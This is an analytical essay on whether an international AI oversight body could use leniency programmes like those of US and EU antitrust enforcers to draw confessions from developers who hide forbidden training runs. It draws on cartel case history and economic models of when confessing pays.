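# Could an international AI body use leniency as US antitrust enforcers do?

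## How US leniency drew confessions from foreign firms

In antitrust law, leniency means immunity or a reduced penalty for an offender who reports the offence and cooperates with the authorities. The offence is usually a cartel, a secret agreement between competing firms to fix prices, divide customers or territories among themselves, or rig bids by deciding in advance which of them will win a contract.

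Cartels are hard to detect because their members hide what they do and customers can seldom tell that a price is inflated. According to GAO's *Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (2011), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, federal prosecutors have relied heavily on leniency since 1993 to uncover cartels. The first firm to confess avoids prosecution, and its evidence helps convict the others.

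Like antitrust enforcers, an international body overseeing AI development would be looking for conduct that people try to hide. It would have no prisons and little power to fine, and the developers (the companies and laboratories that train advanced AI models) might have government backing. The US record is relevant to whether leniency could work for such a body because many of the firms that confessed were foreign, and some had executives whom American courts could not easily reach.

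### What the first firm gets and the second does not

The Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice brings federal criminal antitrust cases, and it grants leniency to only one firm per cartel. The terms depend on when the firm reports. Under the Department's *7-3.000*, the chapter on antitrust crime in its manual for prosecutors, a firm can obtain "Type A" leniency if it reports before the Division has opened an investigation or heard of the cartel from anyone else. The firm must come forward promptly once it discovers the offence, and the confession must come from the company itself, not just from individual managers. It must also cooperate until the investigation ends and make its best efforts to compensate the victims. A firm that coerced others into the cartel, or was clearly its leader, does not qualify. A firm that meets the conditions faces no criminal charge or fine, and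 its current directors, officers and employees also avoid prosecution if they cooperate fully.

After the Division has learned of the cartel, "Type B" leniency is still open to the first firm that qualifies, provided that prosecutors do not yet have evidence likely to convict it. Prosecutors also consider whether immunity would be unfair to others, and they have discretion over whether to protect the firm's employees. A firm that waits until this stage therefore has less assurance of protection for itself and its employees, even if no rival applies first.

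A lawyer who has found signs of a violation can seek leniency before having a complete case. The lawyer names the client and the industry and asks for a "marker", which holds the firm's place at the head of the line while the lawyer investigates. According to GAO, a marker commonly lasts 30 days. The Division then issues a conditional leniency letter and later a final one, normally after it has finished prosecuting the other cartel members. Cooperation requirements have recently increased. Hockeimer, Broz and colleagues (2025) reported in *In Recent Comments DOJ Antitrust Division Signals No Special Treatment* that applicants must now testify before grand juries and at trial.

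A firm that comes second gets no leniency, even if it is only hours late. It can plead guilty and earn a smaller fine by cooperating, but it is still convicted, and its executives may go to prison. *A Matter of Trust*, a speech by Powers, then the Division official in charge of criminal enforcement, gives the packaged seafood cartel as an example. StarKist was fined $100 million, the statutory maximum, and Bumble Bee was fined $25 million because it could not pay more. Prosecutors charged four executives from the two companies; three pleaded guilty and a jury convicted the fourth, Bumble Bee's former chief executive. If either company had obtained leniency, it would have paid no criminal fine and none of its employees would have been prosecuted.

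### The 1978 programme and the 1993 revision

The Division had offered leniency since 1978. Scott Hammond, then its director of criminal enforcement, wrote in *Cornerstones Of An Effective Leniency Program* (2004) that the programme had drawn about one application a year and had not led to the detection of a single international cartel. Under the 1978 rules, a firm could hope for immunity only if it came forward before an investigation began. Even then prosecutors could refuse, so a lawyer could not tell a client whether confessing would bring immunity.

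The U.S. Department of Justice's *Corporate Leniency Policy*, issued on 10 August 1993, removed most of that discretion. A firm that met the conditions before an investigation began received immunity automatically. A firm could also qualify after an investigation had begun, which the old programme did not allow. When a firm qualified automatically, its directors, officers and employees also received immunity if they admitted their part in the offence and kept helping the investigators.

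Leniency applications did not jump at once. In *Detecting And Deterring Cartel Activity Through An Effective Leniency Program*, Hammond (2000) recalled that companies and their lawyers took some time to trust the new policy. He reported that applications then rose more than ten-fold over five years. By 2004, he put the rise since the revision at nearly twenty-fold.

The twenty-fold figure fits the peak years better than typical ones. Using the Division's data, GAO counted 25 applications a year at the peak, in fiscal years 2003 to 2005. There were 78 in the six years before Congress changed the law in 2004 and 81 in the six years after, or about 13 a year in both periods, which is still far more than one a year. Much of the increase came from international cartels. They accounted for 80 of the 139 successful applications from 1994 to 2010, although international companies figured in only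 108 of the Division's 621 criminal cartel cases. Some of those 80 applicants will have been American members of global cartels, so the count does not show how many were foreign. Hammond said in 2000 that foreign-based firms obtained immunity in international cases almost as often as domestic ones did.

Division officials told GAO that one explanation for the international share is that members of international cartels have weaker personal ties to one another than members of domestic cartels do. If they are right, leniency works best against cartels whose members don't trust each other much.

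The new rules may not have caused all of the rise, because penalties were climbing steeply in the same years. Before the revision, no antitrust fine in the United States had reached $3 million. By Hammond's count, the Division obtained more than 30 fines of at least $10 million in the five years to late 2000. A firm deciding whether to confess in 1999 had a clearer promise of leniency than a firm in 1985, but it also faced much heavier penalties if it stayed silent and was caught. The totals don't show how much each change contributed.

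In a 2004 law, Congress raised the maximum prison term from three years to ten and the maximum corporate fine under the antitrust statute from $10 million to $100 million. It also reduced the civil damages that a cooperating leniency applicant could owe. The number of applications barely changed, but nearly twice as many successful applicants reported cartels the Division had not known about, which are the reports prosecutors value most. GAO could not say how much of this was due to the law, since other countries were starting their own leniency programmes at the time.

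### Hammond's three conditions

Hammond told foreign enforcers in 2004 that writing a leniency programme was the easy part, and that firms would use one only if they faced severe sanctions, had a real fear of detection, and could predict how enforcers would treat them.

He held that prison for executives is the most effective sanction, but that a jurisdiction without it can succeed if its fines are too heavy for firms to treat as a cost of doing business. His model was the European Union, which cannot imprison anyone for price-fixing.

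Leniency can only add to an existing fear of detection, because immunity is worth nothing to cartel members who think that nobody will ever catch them. If they think that somebody might, each has to wonder whether the others will confess. Hammond imagined an emergency meeting of five conspirators at which one is missing. The absent man may have missed his plane, or he may be talking to prosecutors. The Division worked to create this kind of suspicion by questioning executives under oath about products other than the one at issue. It also offered firms that were too late to get immunity in one market immunity for reporting a second cartel. More than half of its roughly 50 open international investigations in 2004 had started from leads in an inquiry into a different market.

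The demand for predictability was the hardest for prosecutors to meet, because they had to give immunity to firms they would have preferred to charge. Hammond believed that the more surely firms could foresee the result, the more likely they were to apply. He contrasted the US rules with the European ones in force in 2000, under which a firm had to bring "decisive evidence" of the cartel and could not know beforehand whether its evidence would qualify. The Division set no such test, and this helped its investigation of graphite electrodes, which are used in steel furnaces. The firm that confessed had played a peripheral part and missed the key meetings, but it knew enough for investigators to get search warrants. The other six conspirators then pleaded guilty and paid nearly $300 million in fines. The confession was valuable as a lead because investigators had the power to follow it up.

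Rhône-Poulenc, a French pharmaceutical company, confessed when all three conditions were in place. During the 1990s it had fixed vitamin prices worldwide with competitors that included F. Hoffmann-La Roche of Switzerland and BASF of Germany. By the time it applied for leniency, Hammond said, the Division had been investigating the industry for more than two years, had found cartels in several smaller vitamin markets and was following leads on vitamins A, C and E. Rhône-Poulenc paid no criminal fine. Roche agreed to pay $500 million and BASF $225 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *F. Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF Agree to Pay Record Criminal Fines* (1999). Because the US extradition treaty with France did not cover antitrust offences, Hammond thought the company had acted mainly to avoid a conviction and a heavy fine. It still faced civil claims, and Natural Products Insider's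 *Vitamin Suit Settled* (1999) lists it among the seven firms that settled a suit for $1.05 billion.

Roche had refused an earlier chance to cooperate. In 1997 it pleaded guilty to fixing the price of citric acid and paid $14 million. Investigators told the company they were also looking at vitamins and invited it to cooperate. Two of its top executives denied knowing of any vitamin cartel, and Roche kept leading one. The investigation and the offer were not enough to persuade a firm whose last penalty had been small.

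Most of this account comes from people who ran the programme and were urging other countries to copy it. Connor (2008), an outside evaluation of the Division's record from 1990 to 2007, was less favourable. Criminal cartel case filings fell by 49% between 1995–99 and 2004–06, while there were signs that the cartels coming to light were growing in number, size and harmfulness. Division officials told GAO that they had moved to fewer and larger cases, which accounts for some of the fall. *The Decline in U.S. Criminal Antitrust Cases*, by Ginsburg and Cheng, later found US criminal cartel cases at modern lows and suggested that one reason may be that a firm that confesses in one country now risks large fines in several others. The share of cartels that leniency catches is unknown because nobody knows how many go undiscovered. The safer conclusion is that the revised programme drew far more confessions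 than its predecessor, including from foreign firms, in a period when the consequences of not confessing were also getting much worse.

### What an AI body would be looking for

Suppose a group of states agreed to limit AI development and set up an international organisation (an "AI body") to oversee compliance. The agreement might cap the computing power a developer may use in a training run (the long computation that produces a model) and require developers to declare large runs in advance. The obvious way to cheat would be to conceal a training run. A developer could spread the work over several data centres, record it as something harmless, and end up with a more capable model than its competitors may lawfully build.

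Leniency depends a great deal on who else knows about a forbidden run. In a joint breach, several developers secretly agree to break the rules, for instance by pooling their chips for a forbidden run or covering for each other's false declarations. In a lone breach, one developer breaks the rules and hides it from everyone, including its home state, where it is based and whose government can shield or punish it. In a state-backed breach, the developer acts on its home state's orders or with its help or tolerance.

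Only the joint breach closely resembles a cartel. Each participant holds evidence against the others, so if the AI body spares only the first to report, each has a reason to report before the others do. A lone offender may worry about inspectors or its own employees, but it has no accomplice firm that could report first. US antitrust leniency offers no precedent for this case, because the Division grants leniency for taking part in a conspiracy, which requires at least two parties. In a state-backed breach, a developer that confessed would expose its own government, which could punish it for confessing and might be the only authority able to punish it at all.

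A firm that raises its prices alone usually loses customers, so a price-fixer needs accomplices, any of whom could become a witness. An AI developer can train a forbidden model without a rival's help, and it gains most if its rivals keep to the rules. This is a further difficulty for using leniency in AI, because joint breaches would probably be rarer than solo ones. No such agreement is in force, so there is no record to check this against.

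As of December 2026, no international AI institution is known to have the power to inspect or punish a developer. The existing institutions study AI, discuss it or promote cooperation on it. The United Nations has a scientific panel whose preliminary report offers governments a shared base of evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). It also has a forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first meeting in Geneva in July. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the initiatives announced there, including a child safety pledge and a fund. Planning for a second meeting was under way in November, as the Center on International Cooperation (2026) shows in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*.

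In July, 29 countries, including China and Russia, signed an agreement outside the UN to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), its aims are to promote cooperation and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. They don't include inspections or penalties. In September, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In the same month, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) described each country as seeing the other as the problem. The two governments would have to agree to much more before an AI body had any penalty to waive.

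## When confessing pays: the offender's calculation

An offender deciding whether to confess compares what it can expect if it confesses with what it can expect if it stays silent. Severe sanctions, fear of detection and predictable treatment draw confessions by changing that comparison. Writing it as an inequality makes it easier to see which parts an AI body would lack, and whether strength in one part could make up for weakness in another.

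Consider an offender in the middle of a breach. If it stays silent, it keeps a gain, G. For a member of a cartel, G is the extra profit from inflated prices. For an AI developer, it would be whatever a forbidden model is worth to it. The breach may come to light in two ways. The enforcer may discover it, with probability d, or another party, such as an accomplice or an employee, may report it first, with probability r. The breach stays hidden only if neither happens. If the two events are independent, the chance of that is (1 − d)(1 − r), so the chance of exposure, p, is

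p = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − r).

Exposure doesn't always lead to punishment. Let S be the sanction and e the probability that somebody carries it out once the breach is public. A US court can usually collect a fine from a firm that does business in America, so e is high there. It would probably be lower for an AI body that had to ask governments to act on its findings. A silent offender should expect a sanction of p × e × S.

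An offender that confesses gives up G. It also bears a residual cost, R, which is everything it still suffers after leniency: damages claims, prosecution in another country, reprisal at home, and any part of the sanction that the enforcer doesn't waive. Confession therefore pays when

p × e × S > G + R.

G covers only what the offender would lose by confessing. If a silent offender would also lose its gain when exposed, that loss belongs in S. The distinction would matter for AI because a developer that had finished a forbidden training run would already have the model. An AI body that let confessors keep their models would give them less to lose by confessing, but it would also let them profit from cheating. If it made them delete the models, they would lose the whole gain.

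### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, and money is in millions of dollars. The enforcer has a 20% chance of discovering the breach (d = 0.2), and somebody else has a 25% chance of reporting it first (r = 0.25), so the chance of exposure is p = 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.4. The sanction is 1,000 and is certain to follow exposure (e = 1). The gain is 150 and the residual cost is 100. The table starts from these values and changes one at a time.

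| Case | Chance of exposure | Expected sanction if silent | Cost of confessing | Does confessing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.4 | 400 | 250 | Yes |
| Small sanction (S = 100) | 0.4 | 40 | 250 | No |
| Nobody else to report (r = 0) | 0.2 | 200 | 250 | No |
| Sanction seldom carried out (e = 0.3) | 0.4 | 120 | 250 | No |
| Reprisal at home (R = 300) | 0.4 | 400 | 450 | No |

If the sanction is 100, better detection can't make the programme work, because even an offender certain of exposure would rather pay 100 than give up 250. Roche may have reasoned the same way when it refused to cooperate over vitamins after its small fine over citric acid. If the risk of exposure is 40%, the sanction in the example must exceed 625 before an offender gains by confessing.

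If an offender acts alone and nobody else knows about the breach, r is zero and the only risk is that the enforcer finds it. Confession then pays only if d rises from 0.2 to more than 0.25. If there is an accomplice, confession pays even with d at 0.2, as long as the offender sees more than about a 6% chance that the accomplice will talk.

An AI body that can't punish anyone would depend on governments to raise e. In the example, e has to exceed 0.625, so governments would have to act on roughly two findings in every three. Reprisal by a home state is harder to address, because the body can't waive a penalty that the state imposes. If reprisal raises R to 300, the sanction has to exceed 1,125 to outweigh it.

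Because p, e and S are multiplied together, weaknesses in them compound. A lone offender who faces punishment only three times in ten has an expected sanction of just 60, and S would have to exceed 4,000 for confession to make sense. An AI body would probably have several of these weaknesses at once.

### Why the odds have to change

With the starting values, the offender expected a sanction of 400 in return for a gain of 150, so it should never have begun. If it was calculating, it must have thought the risk was lower at the time. If it put both d and r at 0.05, for example, the chance of exposure was just under 10% and the expected sanction was 97.5, so the breach looked worthwhile. Confession became attractive only because the risk of exposure had since risen.

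*Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) presents one of the first economic models of leniency. In the model, an antitrust authority divides a fixed budget between opening investigations and pursuing them to conviction. Firms decide whether to collude and agree in advance how to respond if they are investigated. They can either keep quiet, or reveal the cartel, accept reduced fines and go back to colluding once the case is over.

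Before an investigation, a cartel's risk of conviction is the chance of an investigation multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. If those are 20% and 60%, the risk is 12%. Once an investigation opens, the risk rises to 60%, and confessing in return for a reduced fine may become worthwhile. In Motta and Polo's model, firms never confess if leniency is available only before an investigation, because nothing has changed since they decided to collude. Motta and Polo therefore favoured keeping the offer open afterwards, as the US programme has done since 1993. They accepted that firms might confess earlier in practice, for instance if more cautious managers took over.

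They also worked out how generous the offer has to be. In 1994 Kaplow and Shavell had studied a single offender who commits a single offence, and found that it will confess as long as the reduced fine is below the fine it expects from silence. If the full fine is 100 and the chance of conviction is one half, any reduced fine under 50 will do. A cartel is different because its profits are still coming in. A firm that confesses loses them for certain, while a silent firm loses them only if the authority convicts it. Leaving aside Motta and Polo's adjustments for time, a firm confesses when

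p × (F + L) > L + reduced fine,

where p is now the chance of conviction once an investigation is open, F is the full fine and L is the profit the firm loses when collusion stops. If L is 40, the left side is 70 and the reduced fine has to be below 30. If L is 100, even complete immunity isn't enough to make the firm prefer confession. A forbidden AI model that went on earning money or giving a military advantage would resemble the cartel more than the single offence.

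Motta and Polo found that whether an authority should offer leniency depends on its budget. Leniency reduces the fine that firms expect to pay, so some may collude that the full fine would have deterred. An authority with enough money to prevent cartels through ordinary fines and investigations should therefore keep the full fines. One with a middling budget does best by offering complete immunity, because confessions save it the cost of long cases. If the budget is very small, the authority can't convict often enough to give firms a reason to confess, and leniency has no effect. A new AI body with few inspectors and no power to compel evidence would probably start out in the same position.

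### What accomplices add

In *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, Spagnolo traced the finding that leniency is useless before an investigation to a simplifying assumption. Motta and Polo had assumed that a firm that secretly undercuts its cartel's agreed price can no longer be convicted of having belonged to the cartel. In reality, the firm would still be liable. Leniency therefore gives it a reason to undercut the others and report them at the same time, because it can take their customers and escape the fine.

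A cartel must be profitable for its members, and because no court will enforce an agreement to fix prices, each member must also prefer loyalty to betrayal. An enforcer needs heavy expected sanctions to make membership unprofitable, but Spagnolo argued that it may need much lighter ones to make betrayal attractive, provided the first firm to report escapes them and the others don't. This is probably the most encouraging result in the theory for an AI body with weak sanctions, but it applies only to joint breaches. To deter a lone breach, the body would have to make the breach itself unprofitable.

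The worked example treated r as fixed, but each accomplice's chance of reporting depends on what it expects the others to do. Harrington and Chang (2015) pointed out in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?* that once one firm applies for leniency, the others do better by applying too. It is therefore always a stable outcome for every firm to rush to confess, and it may also be stable for every firm to stay silent.

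This can happen with two developers who have the starting values from the example. If each is sure that the other will stay silent, silence is better: the gain of 150 less an expected sanction of 200 leaves a loss of 50, while confession costs 100. If each is sure that the other will confess, silence leads to a loss of 850, while racing to confess, with an even chance of coming first, leads to an expected loss of 550. Both are better off if neither confesses, but once each puts the chance of the other reporting above one in seven, confession is the better choice, even allowing for the risk of losing the race. Harrington and Chang cite laboratory evidence that leniency can work even when the enforcer has no chance of finding a cartel on its own, presumably because people fear that others will report them.

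Leniency can also help accomplices enforce their deals. Spagnolo described work with Buccirossi on corrupt deals in which one side has to act first, for example by paying a bribe before receiving the favour. Without leniency, the payer has little leverage over an official who takes the money and does nothing, because reporting the official would get both of them punished. A moderate reduction in punishment for self-reporting makes the payer's threat to report believable, so the deal goes through. A developer that had lent its chips for a forbidden run could use the same threat against a partner that refused to share the finished model.

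Spagnolo's remedy is to pay the first reporter a reward, financed by the fines on the others. A party that would profit from reporting can't credibly promise to keep quiet in return for good behaviour. In his model, high enough fines combined with such a reward can deter every cartel without any inspections. However, an AI body that couldn't collect fines would need its member states to fund the reward.

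### Risk, patience and divided interests

The inequality compares average losses, but real offenders may also care about risk. In the starting case, a firm that stays silent has a 60% chance of paying nothing and a 40% chance of paying 1,000. A cautious firm might pay more than the average loss of 400 to avoid that gamble, so it might confess in some cases where the table shows it staying silent. But caution favours confession only if the firm can predict what confessing will cost. Before Congress changed the law in 2004, a US leniency applicant could owe triple damages to its own customers and to those of its co-conspirators. Spagnolo, among others, thought this deterred firms from applying. A firm with customers in several countries also has to guess how each of the other enforcers will treat it.

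Long relationships can make leniency less effective. *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion* (Emons 2020) models two firms that choose how many markets to collude in, knowing that wider collusion is easier to detect. If they care enough about future profits, the one-time gain from betraying a partner is too small to tempt them, and leniency does not deter collusion. It may even increase it, because the firms can agree to report together whenever investigators appear, each with an even chance of immunity, and then resume colluding. Developers that expected to depend on one another for years might be just as patient, and a developer's dependence on its own government is likely to last even longer.

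A company's managers may not want what its owners want. A manager who risks prison has a personal version of S that no corporate fine includes, and might confess when the company would not. In studies Spagnolo reviewed, Aubert, Kovacic and Rey found that rewards for employees make collusion more expensive, because the firm has to keep everyone who knows about it content. Festerling suggested that companies apply for leniency partly because their managers could otherwise apply first, although under some conditions the same threat leads owners to tolerate the cartel.

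For AI, r would therefore seldom be zero. A large training run needs engineers, and some of them would know that it broke the rules. They would also have residual costs. Spagnolo cited case studies in which whistleblowers struggled to find work and lost friends and sometimes family, and concluded that they need both rewards and very good protection.

The inequality also assumes that the offender has only two choices. Unlike a price-fixer in the US market, a developer might have a third, because its home state could leave the agreement or never join.

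### Whether more confessions mean fewer offences

A rise in confessions could reflect better detection or more crime. To work out when leniency reduces the number of cartels, Harrington and Chang modelled many industries in which cartels form, collapse and form again, and an authority with limited staff. In the model, the more cases the staff have to handle, the less likely they are to win any case in which no one has confessed.

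Leniency reduces the number of cartels if the authority's other enforcement doesn't suffer. This was the usual result in earlier models, in which leniency was assumed not to affect the rest of enforcement. Harrington and Chang dropped that assumption and found that leniency can increase the number of cartels, even when it produces many applications. This happens when penalties are low and a case with a confessor takes nearly as much work as any other.

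The reason is that firms in Harrington and Chang's model apply for leniency after the cartel has broken down, so their confessions don't stop any price-fixing. Handling those confessions still takes up staff who might otherwise have shut down a working cartel. Harrington and Chang had some evidence that this happens in practice. The economist Jun Zhou told them that the firm had applied before the cartel ended in only 13 of 110 European cases with a successful leniency applicant from 1996 to 2012. They also quoted a 2007 account of a European Commission cartel office with about 60 staff and 50 cartels to deal with.

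The inequality shows why so many confessions come from cartels that have already collapsed. Their members have no gain left to protect, so G is zero. In the worked example, an offender who confesses then loses only the residual 100. This makes confession worthwhile in three of the four cases where it had not been: when nobody else might report, when the sanction is seldom carried out, and when the offender faces reprisal at home. It is still not worthwhile when the sanction is only 100. An AI body might likewise hear mostly about forbidden models that newer ones had overtaken. Those reports could still help it understand how developers cheat, but they would come too late to stop the training runs that mattered most.

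Low penalties are a realistic worry. Harrington and Chang noted that Chile capped cartel fines at about $25 million per defendant while it was pursuing a suspected cartel in a chicken market with annual sales of around $1 billion. They found that leniency hurts weak cartels most, because those cartels expect to collapse and a race to confess will probably follow. Stable cartels mainly fear ordinary investigations, so they may last longer if leniency cases crowd those investigations out.

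Two of their results are more hopeful. Leniency reduces the number of cartels if the authority can handle confessions with few resources, and also if it was discovering very few cartels beforehand, since there is little other work to crowd out. A new AI body would have no earlier caseload, so the second result seems to favour it. But that result holds only if the first confessor escapes all penalties, because nobody applies for leniency when the confessor still bears part of the penalty and the chance of discovery is close to zero. Damages claims or reprisal at home would probably have the same effect, so an AI body couldn't count on confessions to make up for having almost no detection of its own.

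Testing any of this against real cartels is difficult. Suppose there are 200 cartels and the authority finds 10% of them, or 20, in a year. If a new policy halves the number of cartels and doubles the detection rate, the authority still finds 20, so the number of discoveries would not show that the policy had worked very well.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, avoided part of this problem by looking at when discoveries happened. If the 1993 revision made detection more likely, discoveries should have risen sharply soon afterwards, as the authorities uncovered existing cartels. If it also discouraged new cartels, discoveries should then have fallen, with fewer left to find. Miller made these predictions precise with a model of cartel behaviour, which he applied to every indictment and "information" (a charge that prosecutors file without a grand jury) that the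 Justice Department issued in cartel cases from 1985 to 2005. Discoveries peaked after the revision and then declined, and his statistical tests were consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence.

This is better evidence than a count of applications, but it comes from one country and one change of policy. The rise in fines over the same period could have deterred some cartels by itself. Fewer discoveries could also mean that the surviving cartels had become better at hiding. Choosing between these explanations requires Miller's model, so the finding depends on how accurate that model is.

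Europe's first leniency programme, introduced in 1996, had less encouraging results. A study by Brenner, using data from 1990 to 2003, found no evidence that the programme had made collusion harder, according to Harrington and Chang's *Endogenous Antitrust Enforcement in the Presence of a Corporate Leniency Program* (2012). This may be because, as Spagnolo describes, firms couldn't predict how much their fines would be reduced, and fines had been low. In 2002 the Commission made immunity from fines almost automatic for the first firm to report a cartel it didn't know about. Applications then rose about tenfold, but fines were also increasing, and the rise doesn't show whether there were fewer cartels.

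## Prison and fines: which sanctions an international body could hold

The worked example treated the sanction as a sum of money. Under US antitrust law, the people who ran the cartel can also be sent to prison. How much an AI body could achieve with leniency depends on whether leniency needs the threat of prison, and on whether a treaty could authorize fines large enough to replace that threat.

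### Why prison moves executives

A company's fine falls mainly on its shareholders. By the time the company pays, the executive who fixed the prices may have collected several years of bonuses and left. Even a personal fine may cost the executive nothing, because the company can reimburse it, but an executive sentenced to prison has to serve the time himself. *Antitrust Criminal Sanctions* (Klawiter 2012) describes how the Division treated two chief executives who had run the graphite electrode cartel together. The foreign executive pleaded guilty, and his company paid his fine. The one in the United States went to prison for 17 months.

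Prison also affects companies whose decision-makers did nothing wrong. The Division runs a separate leniency programme for individuals, and Hammond explained its purpose with a hypothetical case. A secretary tells the company's chief lawyer that her boss has been exchanging prices with competitors. Senior managers knew nothing and would happily fire him. But both he and the secretary risk prosecution, and either can escape it by going to the Division before the company does, which could leave the company without leniency. Prison therefore raises r as well as S in the inequality, even in a lone breach.

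The threat of prison can backfire if leniency protects the company but not its staff, since the managers who decide whether to confess may be the ones who would go to jail. The European Union's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023) lists this as a lesser reason why firms hold back from confessing. Some member states punish individuals for cartel offences, and a 2018 directive aimed to protect the employees of firms that obtain immunity.

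According to Snyder's *Individual Accountability for Antitrust Crimes*, the average US prison term for antitrust defendants rose from 8 months in the 1990s to 24 months in fiscal years 2010 to 2015. Only one foreign defendant went to prison in the 1990s, for 4 months. The number rose to 38 in fiscal years 2000 to 2009, with an average term of 8 months, and to 49 in fiscal years 2010 to 2015, with an average of 15.5 months.

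These dates suggest that prison was not essential to the first wave of foreign confessions. Until 1999, the Division offered foreign executives a deal without prison if they surrendered, pleaded guilty and cooperated, yet applications from companies were already climbing. Klawiter dates the change to 1996, when the American company Archer Daniels Midland paid a $100 million fine, ten times the old statutory maximum, and officials made clear that they would calculate later fines the same way. Large fines may have been enough to persuade foreign companies. However, American members of the same cartels did face prison, and so did any foreign executive who refused the deal and later entered the United States.

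### Cartels that stopped at the US border

Hammond's most striking evidence that prison deters cartels came from those that spared American customers. He said in 2004 that the Division had discovered a significant number of cartels that fixed prices in Europe, Asia and elsewhere but not in the United States, even though their members sold there and for some it was the largest and potentially most profitable market. When investigators asked why, the members said their executives did not want to risk going to jail in the United States.

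Hammond was promoting the Division's methods, and he neither named these cartels nor said how many there were. He said that investigators had verified the explanation, but the members had a motive for offering it, because a cartel that stayed out of the American market had probably broken no American law. The risk of paying triple damages to American customers could also have kept them away. Many other cartels were not deterred. *The Predictability of DOJ Cartel Fines* (Connor and Miller, 2010) counts 128 companies from 39 global cartels that the US government penalised between 1996 and March 2010. Hammond's account is believable evidence that prison deterred some executives, but it does not show how many.

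It is also evidence about deterrence rather than confession, since an executive who decides not to offend has nothing to confess. More worrying for AI, these cartels carried on everywhere else. American consumers were safe from a cartel that operated only in Europe, but a dangerous model could harm them even if its developer had trained it in a country that didn't imprison people for doing so.

### Statutes, courts and custody

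To imprison someone, an enforcer needs a law that makes the conduct a crime, a court that can convict, and the person in custody. The Division had the law and the courts from the beginning, but it had trouble getting custody of people abroad. In 1994 its case over industrial diamonds collapsed because it could not get jurisdiction over foreign defendants and witnesses. It used the deals without prison to get evidence from such people. It stopped offering these deals to key foreign executives in 1999, when a Swiss vitamins executive agreed to serve four months in prison.

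Many defence lawyers expected foreign executives to stay at home after that, but Klawiter counted more than 45, from ten countries, who had submitted to US jurisdiction by 2012. He said they did so because they wanted to keep travelling to the United States for work, because their employers needed them to cooperate and often kept them on afterwards, and because they did not want to live as fugitives whom other countries might detain. He warned that longer sentences would persuade more of them to stay away. The Division therefore relied partly on executives wanting access to the United States. An AI engineer or executive whose colleagues, customers and family were all in one country would have less reason to surrender to a court in another.

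The Division can be tougher when it catches people on American soil. In its investigation of marine hose, which is used to transfer oil at sea, a leniency applicant provided the room for a cartel meeting in Houston and the Division filmed it. Agents arrested the participants in their hotel rooms the next morning. Their sentences ran from 14 to 30 months, at a time when foreign executives usually received six to eight.

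A treaty body would normally have no criminal law, criminal court or police of its own. States could agree to make it a crime to conceal a large training run, but national prosecutors would bring the cases and national prisons would hold the offenders.

The International Criminal Court in The Hague shows how much an international court would depend on states. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, took effect in 2002 and defines the crimes it can try, which include genocide and war crimes. The court has judges and a detention centre but no police, so it relies on states to arrest suspects, and it can't hold a trial without the accused.

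Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, visited South Africa in 2015 and Jordan in 2017 while the International Criminal Court had warrants out for him. Both countries were members of the court, and neither arrested him. Mongolia, another member, did not arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in 2024, a year after the court issued a warrant for him. Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, reached The Hague in 2025 because a Philippine government led by a political rival arrested him and sent him there.

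A company executive would have less protection than a head of state. A government might hand over those responsible if the developer had deceived it, but it is very unlikely to do so if it ordered the breach. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, have not joined the International Criminal Court, and none of the crimes that court can try concerns AI. A new court could be empowered to try an AI offence, but it would still depend on governments to arrest suspects and hand them over. Its warrants could make travel risky, and that risk helped bring price-fixers to the United States to face charges.

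### How the European Commission fines without prison

The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, punishes cartels only by fining companies. Under its 2006 guidelines, it takes up to 30% of a company's annual sales of the product in Europe and multiplies that by the number of years the company took part. It adds 15% to 25% of one year's sales, so that even a short cartel is expensive. It then adjusts for factors such as repeat offences and caps the fine at 10% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year.

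Suppose a firm sold €200 million of the product a year for five years, and the Commission used 18% at both steps. The fine would be €180 million plus €36 million, or €216 million. If the firm's worldwide turnover were €3 billion, it would pay the full amount, because its ceiling would be €300 million. If its turnover were €1.5 billion, the ceiling would reduce the fine to €150 million.

*The Perks of Being a Whistleblower* (Marco Colino, 2017) put the Commission's cartel fines for 2012 to 2016 at close to €9 billion after court reductions. Nearly €3 billion came from one cartel of truck makers. MAN reported it first and paid nothing. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco applied later and received reductions of 40%, 30% and 10%. The US programme would not have offered them these reductions as leniency. More recently, the firm that obtained immunity in a car battery cartel avoided a reported fine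 of $1.13 billion, according to A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*.

With sums like these at stake, companies confess without any threat of prison from the Commission. A study that Marco Colino cites found at least one leniency applicant in 94% of the Commission's cartel cases between 2004 and 2014. That share doesn't show how many cartels stayed hidden, and it partly reflects how few cases the Commission found on its own. The less successful 1996 programme guaranteed the first firm to confess only a 75% reduction in its fine, and just three companies received full immunity under it.

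Leniency applications fell significantly between 2015 and 2021 despite heavy fines, and the Commission asked lawyers, companies and other enforcers why. According to the European Union, the growth of damages claims had become a significant deterrent to applying, especially for firms considering whether to report an undiscovered cartel. Firms also had to deal with more leniency programmes in more countries, and weak independent detection may have made staying silent look safer. In the inequality, R had risen and p may have fallen, while S stayed large.

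Applications then doubled between 2021 and 2022. The Commission thought that the almost €1.7 billion in cartel fines it imposed in 2021 and its return to surprise inspections after the pandemic might both have helped. It had also made it easier to ask for advice anonymously, so the effect of the fines alone is unclear.

### What a treaty could supply

The Commission can collect its fines because EU law binds companies directly. A company can appeal to the EU's courts, but it normally has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee during the appeal. If it refuses to pay, the civil courts of the member states enforce the decision against its assets without reopening the case. Even a company based in Asia or America will usually have subsidiaries, customers or bank accounts that those courts can reach.

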